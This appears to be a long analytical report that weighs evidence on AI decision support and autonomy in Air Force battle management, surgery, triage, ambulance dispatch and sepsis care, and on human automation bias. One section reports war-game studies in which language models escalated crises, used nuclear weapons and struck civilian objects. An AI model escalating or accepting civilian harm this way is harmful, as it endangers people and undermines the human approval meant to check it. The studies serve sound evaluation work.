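Since 2025 the US Air Force has run experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams get about two weeks in Las Vegas to build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. These decision support systems propose an aircraft or weapon to use against a target, or draw up a whole plan, in a simulated war.

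According to Executive Gov, battle managers in the first experiment worked through a combat scenario with only their existing tools and training, which gave the organisers a baseline. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) quotes an official who credited machine support with dramatically shorter decision times and better decisions. The Air Force reported a sevenfold gain in speed, with no more mistakes than people made without the software. Comparing staff with and without a tool is the right design when the tool only advises. But if the same people did similar problems in both phases, practice may explain part of the gain.

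In the second experiment, human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans for striking a set of targets, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Its reporter calculated that the software was about 400 times faster per plan. A commander who needs only one set of options would care more about the total wait, which was about 120 times shorter. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, describing the machines' recommendations as "16-fold faster". These figures can all be accurate if they measure different things.

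The quality of the plans is less clear. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that they "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. Claude said a human would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future, though he expected the error rate to fall once developers had more than two weeks to work.

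Official accounts were more positive. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. According to DefenseScoop, Ohlund called the error rates "commensurate with human error" and said that one fix to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. This does not contradict Claude, since people also produce faulty plans. But the higher figure is an estimate for a corrected version of the program, not a result from the one the company brought.

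The Air Force also reported that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70% of them were valid, each problem would have about 210 usable plans mixed with 90 unusable ones. An officer who spent a minute on each plan would need five hours to check all 300. In practice the officer would look only at the few that the software ranked highest, so the useful measure is how often the top-ranked plan works, which the number of plans generated does not show.

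Officials reported a better result from the third experiment, in September 2025. Seven teams built tools for planning longer sequences of actions, such as relocating aircraft or sending a bomber with the tankers and jamming it needs, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain tried them. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that the software took under a minute and people took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the human plans.

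If these figures hold up, the machine was faster and more accurate, but they compare the best of seven tools with typical human performance. Picking the winner after the test usually exaggerates how good it is, because the winner has often been lucky too. A fairer comparison would run the same tool again on new problems. Henley does not say how many plans the judges scored, or whether they knew which ones came from a machine. It is also odd that the trained operators' plans failed more often than they worked. The operators may have found the scenario or the time limit unfamiliar, in which case their usual performance would be harder to beat.

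Part of the improvement to 97% may also reflect how the test handled weather. The simulation could not fully include it, so organisers added events such as closed airfields by hand. Claude's example of a subtle error in the previous experiment was a sensor that did not suit the weather, and there may have been fewer chances to make that kind of mistake in this test.

The time saved also depends on how long people need to understand a plan they did not write. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, said some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and called them a good starting point. If an officer needs six minutes to check and repair such a plan, the whole process takes seven minutes instead of 19. That is still a large gain, but much smaller than the gain in computing time. Staff who have spent 19 minutes building a plan also know its weak points, which an officer who receives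 a plan in one minute has to look for.

The Air Force planned three more events for 2026, starting in May, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that officials claimed faster decisions from a related experiment that May while they were still analysing the data. At a later event, a member of the Space Force led a crew that included Air Force battle managers. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* quotes officials there on how well-designed tools can reduce operators' mental workload and on how quickly the military can buy them. The claims for speed and accuracy, however, still rest mainly on the 2025 tests, which the Air Force both ran and reported.

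### Surgery, triage and ambulance dispatch

In medical tests, autonomous machines are not always faster than people. In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University had a robot perform a central part of gallbladder removal on organs taken from dead pigs. The robot, which had learned from videos of surgeons, had to clip the duct and artery connected to the gallbladder and cut between the clips, a procedure of 17 steps. It succeeded on all eight gallbladders without human help but took longer than a surgeon.

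In a planned operation a few extra minutes usually do little harm, so c in the formula is small and the case for the robot depends on its error rate. Eight successes are too few to estimate that rate well. A robot that failed in 31% of operations would still have a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, whereas surgeons injure the bile duct in fewer than one in 100 of these operations. A pig's gallbladder on a table also does not bleed or move with a patient's breathing. The result is impressive as engineering, since few machines have carried out so long a sequence on soft tissue without human help, but it does not yet show that the robot is safe.

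Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, is closer to the emergencies that advocates have in mind. In a test published in 2024, Williams and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco gave the language model GPT-4 the notes on pairs of emergency patients and asked which patient was more urgent. On 500 pairs, the model was right 88% of the time and a physician 86%. As in the Cranfield study, the right answer was a human label, here the urgency score that hospital staff had given each patient on arrival. The model also depended on staff to examine the patients and write the notes. In practice, a triage nurse has to decide how urgent one patient is, which is harder than ranking two patients who are known to differ.

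A more recent test of that kind of decision had a worse result. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave 60 cases written by clinicians to ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 52% of the cases that doctors considered emergencies, the system recommended too low a level of care. It recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but it sometimes advised people with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two. The results show how a model can do well on average and still fail the patients for whom delay is most harmful. Nobody gave the same cases to people for comparison, so the test does not show whether a telephone nurse would have done better.

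The estimated gain from faster ambulance dispatch is more modest. In 2021 Theeuwes, van Houtum and Zhang simulated the ambulance service of a Dutch region. They used past records to work out how dispatchers choose an ambulance, then added rules for reassigning ambulances when the situation changes after the first decision. In the simulation, the share of highly urgent requests that an ambulance reached on time rose by 0.77 percentage points.

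That is about 77 more arrivals on time for every 10,000 urgent requests, without buying a vehicle. This gain would be worth having, but it is much smaller than the multiples in the military tests, because driving takes most of the total time and choosing an ambulance takes little. It came from allowing a decision to change, and a human dispatcher with a good display could also change decisions. The simulation cannot show how many of the 77 patients would live longer, so trials are needed to find out whether dispatch software helps real patients.

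### Language models that run a crisis

In war games with language models, researchers study what the models tend to do, especially whether they choose to escalate or to strike civilians. Researchers cannot score accuracy, as they can in the tests above, because nobody knows the right move in an international crisis.

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models play simulated crises between eight fictional countries, with one model playing all the countries in each game. Each game lasted 14 turns, and the models chose from actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at times, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which no company would offer to an army as a finished product. All of these models are now far out of date.

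Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a similar experiment with newer models in 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95% of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, and no model chose to surrender. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when the game had a deadline. A model that looks cautious in a test without time limits may therefore behave differently in urgent decisions, when time seems to be running out.

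The most detailed work on civilian harm is a benchmark from the Oxford Internet Institute, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025). Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises, set in three regions of the world, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. He counted how often the models targeted civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid, and separately counted strikes on "dual-use" objects, which serve both civilians and armies. He also gave strikes a simulated civilian casualty value to measure each model's tolerance for civilian harm.

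All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, almost four times Gemini 2.5's average of 0.90. The average casualty value of strikes was 28.4 for LLaMA and 17.6 for Gemini. Across the models, it rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Most tests consist of a single question, so they would miss a tendency to accept more harm as a conflict goes on.

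Results from war games may not carry over to real command. No army has announced that it will let a chatbot run a country through a nuclear crisis. A real commander has lawyers and intelligence staff, can refuse every option on a list, and knows that any deaths will be real. The models may have learned from novels and films how such stories usually go, and may play to win because the prompt reads like a game. If so, the results show how a model behaves in war stories, and a different prompt could lead to different decisions.

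Drinkall accepts much of this. He offers his results as an illustration of what could go wrong, and does not claim to predict how specialised military systems will behave or to cover all their risks. But he also shows that real military uses of language models are becoming more like the game. The Pentagon's Thunderforge project aims to use them to draft operational plans and play out courses of action for American commands in Europe and the Pacific, and Scale AI has adapted a LLaMA model for military planning. A buyer would have to test an adapted model to learn whether it still has the tendencies he found.

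A more serious weakness is that these results have no human baseline, so they do not show that models are more aggressive than officers would be in the same game with the same options. Human players also take risks in war games that they would avoid in life. Until researchers give officers and models the same crises, the games cannot show whether a machine would make things worse. They can still be used to compare models. If one model strikes civilian objects almost four times as often as another in the same simulations, an army that treats the two as interchangeable is taking a risk that it could measure beforehand.

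A human approver would see such a model's output as one of several recommended plans. In the DASH tests, the typical error was in a technical detail that an expert could check against the weather report. A plan that accepts slightly more civilian harm each day may contain no technical mistake, which makes the added harm harder for a reviewer to notice.

### Simulated and operational evidence in emergency response

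The broadest attempt to compare simulated results with real use is a review by Liu, Chu and Feng (2026), *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System*. It covers 198 studies from 2010 to 2025 on automation in earthquakes, floods, fires, industrial accidents and epidemics. They use the word "automation" both for systems that support human decisions and for those that partly replace them.

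The reviewers scored studies out of ten on five points, including whether the results came from realistic conditions, whether there was a baseline, and whether the study reported safety figures such as false alarms and missed detections. A study without safety figures could not get the top grade. This approach is sensible because a program that performs well in a simulated flood may never have been tested with a broken sensor or a dead telephone line.

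The evidence is strongest for systems that make the fewest decisions themselves. *Response to Referee #1*, the researchers' published answer to a reviewer, reports moderate to strong support for automated sensing, early warning and decision support in several kinds of hazard. But systems that coordinate a response by themselves, or that learn and adapt, exist mostly as simulations, prototypes or small pilots. In the systems already in use, people generally still oversee the critical decisions. Liu and colleagues also conclude that researchers have not adequately validated the real-world performance of AI decision-making systems.

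Some field evidence is encouraging. Studies cited in the review found that drones cut the time needed to deliver a defibrillator by two to eight minutes. But systems can fail in conditions that simulations leave out. After the 2018 earthquake in Indonesia, damage to power and communications brought down the automated response, and bad weather and short battery life kept drones from filling the gap. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, radiation and signal interference delayed the robots. In both places, the disaster hampered the equipment meant to respond to it, an effect that tests on stored images or past calls cannot reproduce.

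The review by Liu and colleagues has weaknesses of its own. It appeared in January 2026 as a preprint and was still under review at *Natural Hazards and Earth System Sciences*, according to the preprint's page. When the researchers screened the literature again for the referees, the number of studies fell to 193, a count they repeat in *Response to Referee #2*. They also propose a new architecture for emergency systems, with 6G networks and blockchain, but support it with a hypothetical case in which it outperforms existing methods, which is weak evidence by their own standards.

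None of this changes the main pattern, and the published evidence is probably biased in the machines' favour. Researchers tend to publish working prototypes and simulations with good results, and failed deployments rarely reach a journal. *Response to Referee #1* acknowledges this and warns that the published record may make some AI systems look more ready for use than they are.

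## Randomised trials in ambulance dispatch and hospitals

Software can classify every recorded emergency call correctly and still change nothing when an ambulance service installs it. The dispatcher may already have recognised the cardiac arrest, may distrust the alert, or may have no ambulance to send. An accuracy score does not measure these effects, because it only compares the software's answers with the correct ones. A randomised trial shows whether the tool changed what happened, because random assignment spreads busy nights and experienced dispatchers about equally between cases with the tool and cases without it.

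Comparisons without randomisation can mislead. If fewer patients die after a hospital installs a warning system, the reason may be that the hospital also hired more nurses that year. If patients do better when doctors act on an alert than when they ignore it, the doctors may have acted mainly on the cases that were easiest to treat.

Until recently there were few randomised trials of AI in ambulance dispatch or hospitals. Lam, Cheung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice*, searched 11,839 articles from before mid-July 2021 and found only 39 randomised trials of AI tools, 15 of them on endoscopy. The tools outperformed usual care in 30 of the 39, and in 21 of those 30 they improved outcomes that the reviewers considered clinically relevant. But these outcomes included extra tests and changes of treatment as well as survival,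 and 35 of the trials had fewer than 1,000 participants. The reviewers classed only one trial, in Copenhagen, as emergency medicine.

### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

Nurses and paramedics answer about 130,000 calls a year at Copenhagen's emergency medical service. When they suspect a cardiac arrest, they send an ambulance and a second vehicle with a doctor, and talk the caller through chest compressions. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a program that analyses the words spoken in each call. It recalculates the probability of an arrest every second and raises an alert when the probability passes a set threshold.

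Between September 2018 and December 2019 the program processed 169,049 calls. It did not process a quarter of the service's calls because its servers lacked capacity. It flagged 5,847 calls as suspected cardiac arrests, and 5,242 of these entered the trial. In about half of them, an alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen, and the dispatcher could either ignore it or immediately send the full response for a cardiac arrest. In the other half, the program recorded the alert without showing it. Most of the alerts were false. Further exclusions, such as calls where someone had already started compressions, left 654 confirmed arrests to compare, 318 with a visible alert and 336 without.

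The program detected 85.0% of the 1,110 cardiac arrests among all the calls it processed, while dispatchers detected 77.5%. Its specificity was lower, at 97.4% against 99.6%, and because fewer than one call in 100 concerned an arrest, only 17.8% of its alarms were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers'.

Yet showing dispatchers the alert made almost no difference. They recognised 93.1% of the arrests when the alert was visible and 90.5% when it was hidden, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). They took about 1.7 minutes to do so in both groups. They began giving instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of calls with the alert and 61.9% without, after about two and a half minutes in both groups. On average, dispatchers recognised an arrest 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one.

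Blomberg and colleagues think the dispatchers did not follow the alerts, and regret not training them more. That is probably part of the explanation, since dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests even with an alert on the screen. Psychologists have found that people sometimes reject machine advice even when it is right. But these dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts, because 2,122 of the 2,581 in their group (82%) were false.

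The trial also left the alerts little room to improve recognition. It included only arrests that the program had detected, and these were apparently easier for people to recognise too, since dispatchers recognised 90.5% of them without help. The researchers had sized the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, which would have required a recognition rate above 100%. By a standard calculation, their results are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about seven points. A gain that large would matter to patients, so the trial does not show that the alerts were useless.

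Another possible explanation is that the same dispatchers handled calls in both groups. If earlier alerts had taught them what to listen for, they would have improved on calls without an alert too, which would hide part of the benefit. The trial was far too small to show an effect on survival. Patients' hearts started beating again in 31.8% of cases with a visible alert and 28.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

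The researchers estimated what would have happened if dispatchers had acted on every alert. Dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests across the two groups, and recognised the others about 20 seconds sooner. The service would also have sent 1,519 more full responses to patients who were not in cardiac arrest, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. These extra responses would have increased its lights-and-sirens dispatches by 2.7%.

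Suppose again that each minute without compressions causes 0.01 deaths on average, and that missing an arrest delays compressions by five minutes. Full compliance would then have saved about 2.7 lives by catching additional arrests and about two by gaining seconds on the other 600. It would have been worthwhile as long as fewer than about one in 320 of the extra responses caused a death elsewhere. The estimate may understate the harm, because the researchers left out the roughly two-thirds of the 4,283 false alerts that had received a full response anyway. Many of those patients were presumably very ill for other reasons, but in the group with visible alerts, some may have received the full response only because of the alert.

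### Choosing who gets the first ambulance in Sweden

Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested software on a different decision, made when at least two low-priority patients were waiting and a single ambulance became free. The trial, MADLAD, ran from 2021 to 2024 in two Swedish regions with about half a million inhabitants and 32 ambulances at peak times.

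The dispatcher first excluded any situation in which something other than medical risk should determine the choice, such as the patients' locations or someone lying outdoors in the cold. The dispatcher then selected the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button. In about half the situations, chosen at random, the software marked the patient with the highest predicted risk, in red for high confidence and orange for low. In the rest, it calculated the risks but did not show them. Either way, the dispatcher consulted the nurses who had taken the calls and then decided.

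The software used 2,367 pieces of information, mostly words from the nurses' notes and answers to their standard questions. From these it predicted abnormal findings when the crew arrived, a drive to hospital with lights and sirens, treatment by the crew, and admission to hospital or death. It combined the four predictions into one risk score, giving the most weight to abnormal findings.

The researchers judged the choices by the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs such as pulse, breathing and temperature. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient who had the highest score when staff later measured their vital signs. If the patients had equal scores, any choice counted as correct.

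The trial included 1,245 situations with 2,764 patients. The first ambulance went to the sickest patient, by this measure, in 68.3% of situations with the tool and 62.5% without it. The odds of a correct choice, meaning correct choices divided by incorrect ones, were 1.28 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, p = 0.047).

Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time. The dispatchers alone beat chance by about seven percentage points and, with the tool, by almost 13, so the gain of six points nearly doubled their margin. They did little better than chance on their own either because they had little to go on over the telephone or because they were weighing things that the score leaves out, such as severe pain in a patient with normal vital signs. On a second measure, which combined treatment, hospital admission and death with the crew's findings, the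 gain was similar, from 63.0% to 69.6%.

The evidence for this gain is fragile. The researchers had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped early because one of them needed the results for a doctoral thesis. Stopping for a deadline should not bias the result as stopping after a good result would, but the smaller sample leaves more uncertainty. They also had to estimate missing vital signs with a method that uses random numbers, and they acknowledge that changing the starting point of the random-number generator can move the result across the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Counting ties as correct raises both percentages and should not favour either group except by chance, but chance could be enough to change whether a result this close to the threshold is significant.

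Some dispatchers may also have got around the random assignment by repeating a comparison until they received the software's advice. The researchers discarded 350 comparisons because the dispatcher had repeated them without sending an ambulance in between, and 200 of these had started in the group without the tool. Patients in the two groups were similar in age and sex, so this probably did not distort the result much. The repeats also suggest that these dispatchers wanted the advice, whereas the Copenhagen researchers inferred the opposite about theirs.

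The dispatchers mostly followed the tool too. They chose the patient with the highest predicted risk in 80.9% of situations when they could see the prediction, and in 54.0% when they could not. The tool therefore changed about 27 choices in every 100 but added only about six correct ones. Many of the changes must have made no difference, or corrected some choices while spoiling others.

After the dispatcher pressed the button, the ambulance set off in a median of 96 seconds with the tool and 202 seconds without it. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the difference is large, and a visible ranking may well have shortened the discussion with the nurses. But the patients who got the first ambulance had already waited about half an hour, and the median wait for all patients was 45 minutes in both groups. When dispatchers choose between low-priority patients, choosing the right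 patient matters more than deciding two minutes sooner.

Spangler and colleagues estimate that 72.2% of choices would have been correct if dispatchers had always followed the tool. Since dispatchers overruled it in about 19% of situations, the tool's choice must have been correct about 20 percentage points more often than theirs in those cases. Dispatchers also made little use of the colour code, following red and orange markings about equally often, although the patient marked in red was the sickest 78.5% of the time and the patient marked in orange 67.4%.

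MADLAD may have succeeded where the Copenhagen trial failed partly because the tool's advice came at a better moment. The Swedish dispatchers asked for it when they had to choose and had little else to help them. In Copenhagen, the alert interrupted dispatchers during calls. It was usually wrong, and when it was right, they were mostly about to reach the same conclusion anyway.

### Sepsis warnings in hospitals

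Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is an obvious candidate for warning software. Its early signs are easy to miss, patients do worse when treatment starts late, and hospitals already record many of the measurements the software would need.

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic, an electronic health records company, before outsiders had tested it adequately. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. It detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alarms were correct, or about seven false alarms for each correct one, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review that calls for independent testing before such tools spread. The Michigan test did not show whether the alarms helped or harmed patients, but any benefit is limited because the model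 misses most cases.

Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024) tested a much simpler warning in a large randomised trial, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*. The alert uses a fixed rule, not machine learning. It appears when a patient shows at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Under the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alerts were to start hidden in all 45 wards. Every two months they would become visible in five more wards, chosen at random, and a nurse and a doctor would then have to acknowledge each one.

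Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises intensive care trials, reports results for 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals. On wards with visible alerts, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on wards without them. After statistical adjustment, however, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alerts (95% interval 7% to 23% lower), or about one fewer death for every 206 patients screened.

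Both results can be right. The wards turned on the alerts group by group, so patients with visible alerts tended to come later, and more of them arrived with COVID-19 (11.8% against 5.2%). If deaths stayed level while patients became sicker, the alerts may well have saved lives. But the estimate depends on how well the statisticians accounted for other changes in those hospitals during the pandemic.

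The alerts did change treatment. Among patients who triggered one, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8% when they could not. Some of the extra treatment may have done harm. With visible alerts, the odds of a new infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotics, were 30% higher, and the odds of starting dialysis or similar treatment were 20% higher. Dialysis may also have increased because patients who would otherwise have died lived long enough to need it.

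Machine learning has bolder claims but weaker evidence. In May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) repeats the university's statement that the system has cut deaths by nearly 20%. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a study in which researchers monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom the software had flagged before they received antibiotics. The death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff responded to the alert within three hours. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to a quick or slow response, and staff may have responded faster when the signs were clear or the ward was quiet.

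Pooling many studies does not remove this problem. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* combined 36 studies of sepsis alerts and estimated that they reduce the risk of death by 29%, or by 44% if they use machine learning. Only six of the 36 were randomised trials, and the researchers used the results of the other 30 as the starting point for their estimate. The later Saudi trial found no reduction in the risk of death before adjustment, and a reduction about half as large as the pooled 29% after adjustment.

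Smaller randomised trials have mostly measured how quickly patients get antibiotics. At a hospital in Thailand, a machine-learning alert raised the share who got them within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, although the median time fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. A trial with 598 emergency patients combined a warning flag with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The message may have mattered as much as the warning, because it brought in someone who could speed up the treatment. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* similarly argues that the effect of hospital monitoring may depend on every step from measurement to response, not only on the algorithm's accuracy.

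In a June 2026 trial, the software gave its advice only after treatment. Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 66 emergency physicians in San Diego to either the usual process or feedback from a language model (*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*). When a patient left the hospital, the model read the records and checked whether the physician had completed the steps that Medicare, the American public insurer, uses to rate sepsis care. Physicians who received the feedback completed all the required steps for 82.9% of patients, compared with 70.1% for the others.

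There was no significant difference in deaths or intensive-care admissions, but with only 301 patients the trial could hardly have detected one. Part of the improvement may have been in documentation. The largest difference was in a requirement to give a set amount of fluid, which Boussina and colleagues describe as sensitive to how physicians document it. A physician who rated the trial for an evidence service at McMaster University added that participants knew their group, which could have influenced which patients they took on. The group with feedback treated 180 patients and the other group 121.

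Some alerts do seem to save lives. In the trial *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, software warned doctors about patients whose heart tracings suggested a high risk of death. Those patients received more intensive care, and 0.2% of them died of heart causes, compared with 2.4% of similar patients whose doctors got no warning. The size of the effect is very uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from a 44% to a 99% reduction in risk. The researchers also do not know exactly how the alerts prevented deaths. One plausible reason is that the software detected a risk that doctors could not easily see, whereas the dispatchers in Copenhagen already recognised nine out of ten of the arrests that the program found.

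### Would the software do better alone?

In all of these dispatch and sepsis trials, a dispatcher, nurse or doctor decided what to do, so none let software act alone. Lam and colleagues' list does include a trial of an autonomous system, which measured blood sugar and delivered insulin day and night to people with type 1 diabetes at home. But such a system can adjust a dose every few minutes as it measures the effect, whereas a dispatcher may not be able to get an ambulance back for an hour. Implanted defibrillators also act alone, though they respond to a single condition they can measure directly.

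In the closest hospital example, software automates only the call for help. At the 11 hospitals of RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, it recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts a rapid response team when the risk reaches the highest level. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* reports that deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and that a team responded during 37.5% of their hospital stays, up from 25.3%. These results are consistent with the idea that skipping a human step brings help sooner. But the study compared results before and after the software was introduced and was not a randomised trial, so it cannot establish the headline's claim that the software cut deaths.

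Advocates of autonomy can point to the estimates of what would have happened if staff had always followed the software. In both dispatch trials, staff who overruled it made the results worse by the researchers' main measure. More training or clearer screens might get staff to follow good advice, but removing the need for their approval would guarantee that it is carried out.

The estimates alone do not justify that step, because the researchers made them after the fact and assumed that nothing else would change. The Copenhagen researchers counted the additional ambulances but not the patients who might have waited longer because of them. Dispatchers kept ambulances free for other emergencies by rejecting false alarms, but a measure that counts only recognised arrests leaves out this benefit.

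The case for autonomy is even weaker for sepsis. Antibiotics and large amounts of fluid can harm patients who do not need them, and a program with Epic's rate of false alarms would treat seven patients without sepsis for every one with it. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* concludes that hospitals can reasonably use such software for advice now, but that unsupervised use needs stronger evidence. That evidence would have to come from a trial in which the software acts, because staff filter out some of its errors when it only gives advice.

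The Copenhagen program could be a candidate for autonomous dispatch, with each alert automatically sending an ambulance while the dispatcher keeps questioning the caller. But a patient in cardiac arrest also needs chest compressions right away, and a dispatcher who does not believe the alert will not tell the caller to start them.

The Swedish results suggest a more limited form of autonomy, in which the software decides when its confidence is high and the dispatcher decides the rest. Spangler and colleagues estimate that 71.8% of choices would then have been correct, almost as many as with full compliance. Low-priority patients would be a relatively safe group to try it on. However, the dispatchers had already removed the situations in which distance, weather or help at the scene should decide the choice. Software that chose by itself would have to recognise those situations, and the trial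 did not test whether it can.

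## How people handle machine advice: experiments and surveys

Human approval is the usual safeguard against machine error. Its value depends on the formula's q, the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch, and s, the share of right decisions that they block. Hospital trials reveal little about either because nobody deliberately gives doctors wrong advice about real patients, but experimenters can do so with invented cases.

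Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies. It can lead to errors of commission, such as approving a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a missile launcher, and errors of omission, as when a dispatcher stops listening for signs of cardiac arrest because the software usually detects them. Algorithm aversion is the opposite: rejecting machine advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. The Copenhagen dispatchers who did not benefit from correct alerts may have been an example.

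A single mistake does not prove either bias. Someone who always follows a system that is right 95% of the time will be wrong in one case out of 20, but may still do better than someone who keeps second-guessing it.

### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet identified ten aircraft. Some of the features were hidden, and the cadets had either ten or seven seconds for each aircraft.

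The cadets gave a first answer, usually received advice, and could then change their minds. The researchers told them that the adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that it was either extensively tested or still in testing. Right and wrong advice was assigned at random, so the advice was right about half the time whatever the label. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022.

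In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice score. The raw counts give similar rates if the AI was wrong in about half of the trials.

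Kahn and colleagues' figures for algorithm aversion are less reliable. They report that cadets rejected right advice from the AI in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups were much more prone to aversion than to automation bias. But these figures almost certainly include trials in which the AI agreed with the first answer, so a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed counts as "averse". Each cadet had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in about four-ninths of them, or about 524 trials for 236 cadets. That is close to the reported 516, so the researchers cannot have left out the trials without a disagreement. The civilian total fits the same calculation.

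The cadets were right in 77% of practice rounds. If they did as well in the experiment, about 199 of their 229 supposed rejections were cases of agreement, and about 30 were real. The civilians were right in 52% of practice rounds, so the same assumption leaves about 300 real rejections out of 718. On this rough estimate, real aversion occurred in about 6% of the cadets' trials and 19% of the civilians', so the two groups may differ greatly even though their published figures are nearly identical. The estimate is uncertain because the timed rounds were harder than the practice.

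The automation-bias figures have a similar flaw. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, but the 8.3% and 18.2% also include people whose wrong first answer matched the AI's advice. If the practice scores are representative, cadets gave up a right answer on the AI's advice about 10% of the time, and civilians about 35%.

The cadets therefore probably did handle the advice better, but the reason is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's military training and its teaching about AI helped. Yet in their statistical model, only being a cadet predicted whether people followed wrong advice, while knowledge of AI, experience with it and practice scores did not. The cadets may simply have tried harder, since their course director had invited them and offered a little extra credit. Many civilians had practice scores little better than chance, so it made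 sense for them to defer to an adviser they had been told was extensively tested.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was supposedly well tested and in 4.6% when it was not. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. (The paper's summary table gives an overall switching rate of 14%, but its text gives 6.5%, so the size of these effects is uncertain.) The researchers see the cadets' greater response to "tested" advisers as a sign of well-judged trust. But the "tested" advice was no more accurate than the rest, so an army could get the same response by overstating how well it had tested a system.

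The participants were students filling in a survey that took about 12 minutes, and no lives depended on their answers. The civilians answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The design could not detect errors of omission because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

### Does knowing about AI help?

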